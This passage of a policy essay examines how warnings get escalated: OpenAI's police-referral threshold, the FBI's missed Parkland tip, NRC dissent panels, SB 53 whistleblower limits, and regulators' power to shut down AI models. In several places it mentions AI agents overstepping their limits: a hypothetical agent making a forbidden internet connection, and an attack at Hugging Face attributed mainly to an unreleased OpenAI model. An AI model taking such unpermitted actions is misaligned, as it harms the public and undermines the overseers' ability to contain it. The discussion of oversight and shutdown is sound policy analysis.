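Suppose reviewers see 10,000 alarming accounts in a year, and ten belong to people who will attack someone. With a high threshold, they refer 100 accounts to the police, including three of the ten. With a low threshold, they refer 3,000, including nine of the ten. They therefore refer six more attackers with the low threshold, but also about 2,900 more harmless people, or roughly 480 for each additional attacker.

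Whether that is acceptable depends largely on what the police do next. Sending armed officers to 480 homes would cause a lot of fear and probably some injuries. Checking 480 names against firearms licences and earlier emergency calls would still be an intrusion, but it would do much less harm and would use information that OpenAI does not have. A company and a police force could agree on such a check before a difficult case arises.

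The word "imminent" also made the threshold a poor fit for this danger, because the attack came about eight months after the ban. An account can be alarming without any sign that its owner will act soon. OpenAI could have scheduled another review in a month, but banning the account had removed its best source of new information. OpenAI found the attacker's second account only after the police released the name.

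OpenAI has since made its criteria for police referrals more flexible. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time, and specialists in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. Some of these changes came before the shooting. O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the same account to the police, and promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Nobody knows whether a referral in June would have prevented the attack.

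Governments and courts are also pressing for more referrals. Canada's Bill C-34 would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and have crisis protocols for violence and self-harm, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general has asked for a Criminal Code change to make AI companies accountable. The New York Times (2026) reported that victims' families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April, and survivors later filed 30 in one week. If companies are penalized only for failing to report people, they may start reporting almost everyone, as banks did with suspicious transactions.

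#### The tip about the Parkland gunman

On 14 February 2018, a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. The FBI had received two warnings about him. One came in September 2017, when a man in Mississippi reported a YouTube comment by someone who planned to become "a professional school shooter". The username was the gunman's real name. Agents interviewed the man, searched databases and closed the lead without identifying the comment's author, as The Washington Times (2018) and other outlets reported.

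A much clearer warning came on 5 January 2018, when a person close to the gunman called the FBI's national tip line and described his guns, his desire to kill people and the possibility that he would attack a school. In a statement reprinted in ABC13's *FBI failed to investigate tip on school shooter*, the FBI acknowledged that staff should have treated the call as a potential threat to life and sent it to the Miami field office. They did not, and the attack came 40 days later.

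David Bowdich, then the FBI's acting deputy director, visited the call centre and suggested that bad judgement was the cause, according to the Associated Press (2018). He told senators that the FBI "clearly should have done more", though nobody could know whether doing more would have prevented the attack. The FBI later told Congress that it had given the call centre more supervisors, training and quality checks.

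The FBI already had a suitable rule in January 2018 and needed to make sure that staff followed it. More supervision would have made little difference at OpenAI, where staff did not report the account to the police because it fell short of the written threshold. An overseer that investigates a missed warning should find out whether staff broke a suitable rule or followed an unsuitable one before it changes anything. A referral also moves a warning into somebody else's queue. If OpenAI had told the police in June 2025, an officer at a call centre might have closed the report, as happened with the Parkland warning.

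### When a manager blocks a warning

Escalation rules usually send a warning to a manager, who may be the person with the most to lose from acting on it. Managers at Reagan airport discouraged reports that made their facility look bad, and the FDA scientist who studied Vioxx could not overrule the office that had approved the drug. In such cases, employees need a way to send the warning to someone else.

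#### Formal dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a procedure for employees who believe one of its decisions is wrong. Its Management Directive 10.159 calls their objections "differing professional opinions". An employee first discusses the disagreement with a supervisor and can then submit it in writing. A senior manager appoints a panel of three to examine it, including one person from a list the employee proposes. The manager decides after reading the panel's report, and the employee can appeal to a higher official.

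Michael Peck, a former NRC inspector at California's Diablo Canyon plant, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The panel disagreed, and the NRC rejected his appeal in 2014. The NRC gave Peck a serious hearing and a written answer, but let the plant keep running while it considered his objection.

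An AI laboratory could use a similar panel, but it would have to work much faster. Two or three people from outside the team's chain of command could hear an objection within a day. If the objection concerns a behaviour on the laboratory's list of triggers, the activity should stay paused until they decide. The NRC's procedure would need fewer changes for less urgent disputes, such as whether a model is safe enough to release next month.

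#### Whistleblower protection under SB 53

California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a person inside the company with power to investigate. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform directors about the reports every quarter.

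*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. Suppose an engineer who maintains a laboratory's servers notices an AI agent making a forbidden connection to the internet. SB 53 may not cover her because assessing safety risks is not her job, and one forbidden connection is far from proof of a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law might protect her if she tells the government about a suspected violation, but she would have to work out that a violation had occurred. A monthly update is also far too slow for a danger that may grow within hours.

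#### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out, but gave no further details.

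The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company told him it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's request. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

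The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can have legitimate reasons to keep details of its models and security confidential, even from an investigator it has invited, and employees can break confidentiality rules with good intentions. OpenAI might also have strictly enforced a vague rule because the researchers had become inconvenient. Someone outside the company's management would have to compare the messages with the policy.

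The three researchers fear that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals have discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety. This could happen even if the company's account is accurate, because colleagues who don't know exactly what the three did wrong cannot tell what is safe to say. A laboratory can reduce the problem by agreeing in writing, before an outside investigation begins, what its staff may share with the investigators. It could also have an independent director review any dismissal of a safety researcher before it takes effect.

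SB 53 might not protect an employee who warns an outside evaluator such as METR, because such an evaluator is not among the recipients the law lists. Sending the same warning to the Attorney General would give the employee better protection against dismissal.

### What regulators can stop

Escalating a report to the head of a regulator may achieve nothing if the regulator has no power to act on it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a reactor to shut down immediately. In March 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, although no accident had happened. AI regulators have much weaker powers, especially over models that a company uses only internally.

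| Authority | What it can do now | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Receive and review reports | Cannot demand a follow-up report or stop a model |
| European Commission | Demand access to a model, require its provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine a provider that refuses | The duties begin when a model reaches the market |
| US state attorneys general | Demand documents, sue, and ask a court to order a company to stop | Usually act after the harm, and a court order takes time |

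After the Hugging Face attack, 15 state attorneys general pressed OpenAI for more information and Alabama's issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop. A subpoena can produce evidence that a company would not volunteer, but it does not stop an agent. The European power to withdraw a model would also have been little use because, according to The Next Web, the model mainly responsible had never been on the market.

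In November, the Governor of California released recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would have to develop containment protocols, verified in advance, for shutting down their models. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful versions of itself without human input. These measures all still need legislation.

The power to shut a model down would not have prevented the July attack without earlier reports. The breach fell below California's reporting threshold, and OpenAI had begun stopping its evaluations two days before it told the public. Wider reporting of near misses is therefore at least as important as shutdown power.

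The law would also have to define a shutdown. A developer that controls the computers can easily end one evaluation. But a released model may be running in thousands of companies' products, some of them in hospitals, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are already public. The state should be able to order something narrower than a full shutdown, such as withdrawing one version or removing its access to outside systems, when that would avoid most of the harm.

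Companies will object that an official who does not understand a model could cause enormous losses by mistake. The threshold *C* / *H* supports part of this objection, because stopping a widely used model costs far more than stopping an internal test and so needs stronger evidence. Lawmakers could let a named official issue a 72-hour stop order, and require a judge or an expert panel to approve any extension. They should also say who decides when that official is unavailable, and what the company must show before restarting the model.
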